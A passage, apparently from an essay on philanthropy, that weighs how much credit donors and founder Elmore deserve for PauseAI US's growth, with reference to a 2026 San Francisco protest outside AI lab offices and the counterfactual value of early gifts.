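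Nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). That was about eight times the turnout at the 2023 protest at Meta. The marchers included academics, former AI lab employees and members of QuitGPT as well as PauseAI, so Elmore's group could take credit for only part of the increase.

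Even for PauseAI US alone, credit is hard to divide. If it would have closed without Colbourn's gift in 2023, without his bitcoin in 2024, or without the Future of Life Institute's grant in 2026, then each payment was necessary and could be credited with the whole organization, for a total of 300%. Elmore's unpaid work could be given full credit just as reasonably.

The payments may also have mattered less than this. Elmore wrote in 2024 that the smallest possible PauseAI US was herself earning enough to live in the Bay Area, and that she would keep it going unless she absolutely could not afford to. If so, losing one donor would have made the group smaller or slower but would not have ended it. She might also have found another donor. However, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) considered grassroots groups still badly underfunded in November 2026. Gates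 had founded such a group and so was not neutral, but if willing donors were scarce, each early payment would have been more valuable.

A fairer test of an early payment is what would have happened over the next few months without it. Without Colbourn's first gift, Elmore might have had to look for another job. The gift may have let her begin full-time work sooner and hold the Meta protest before the summit.
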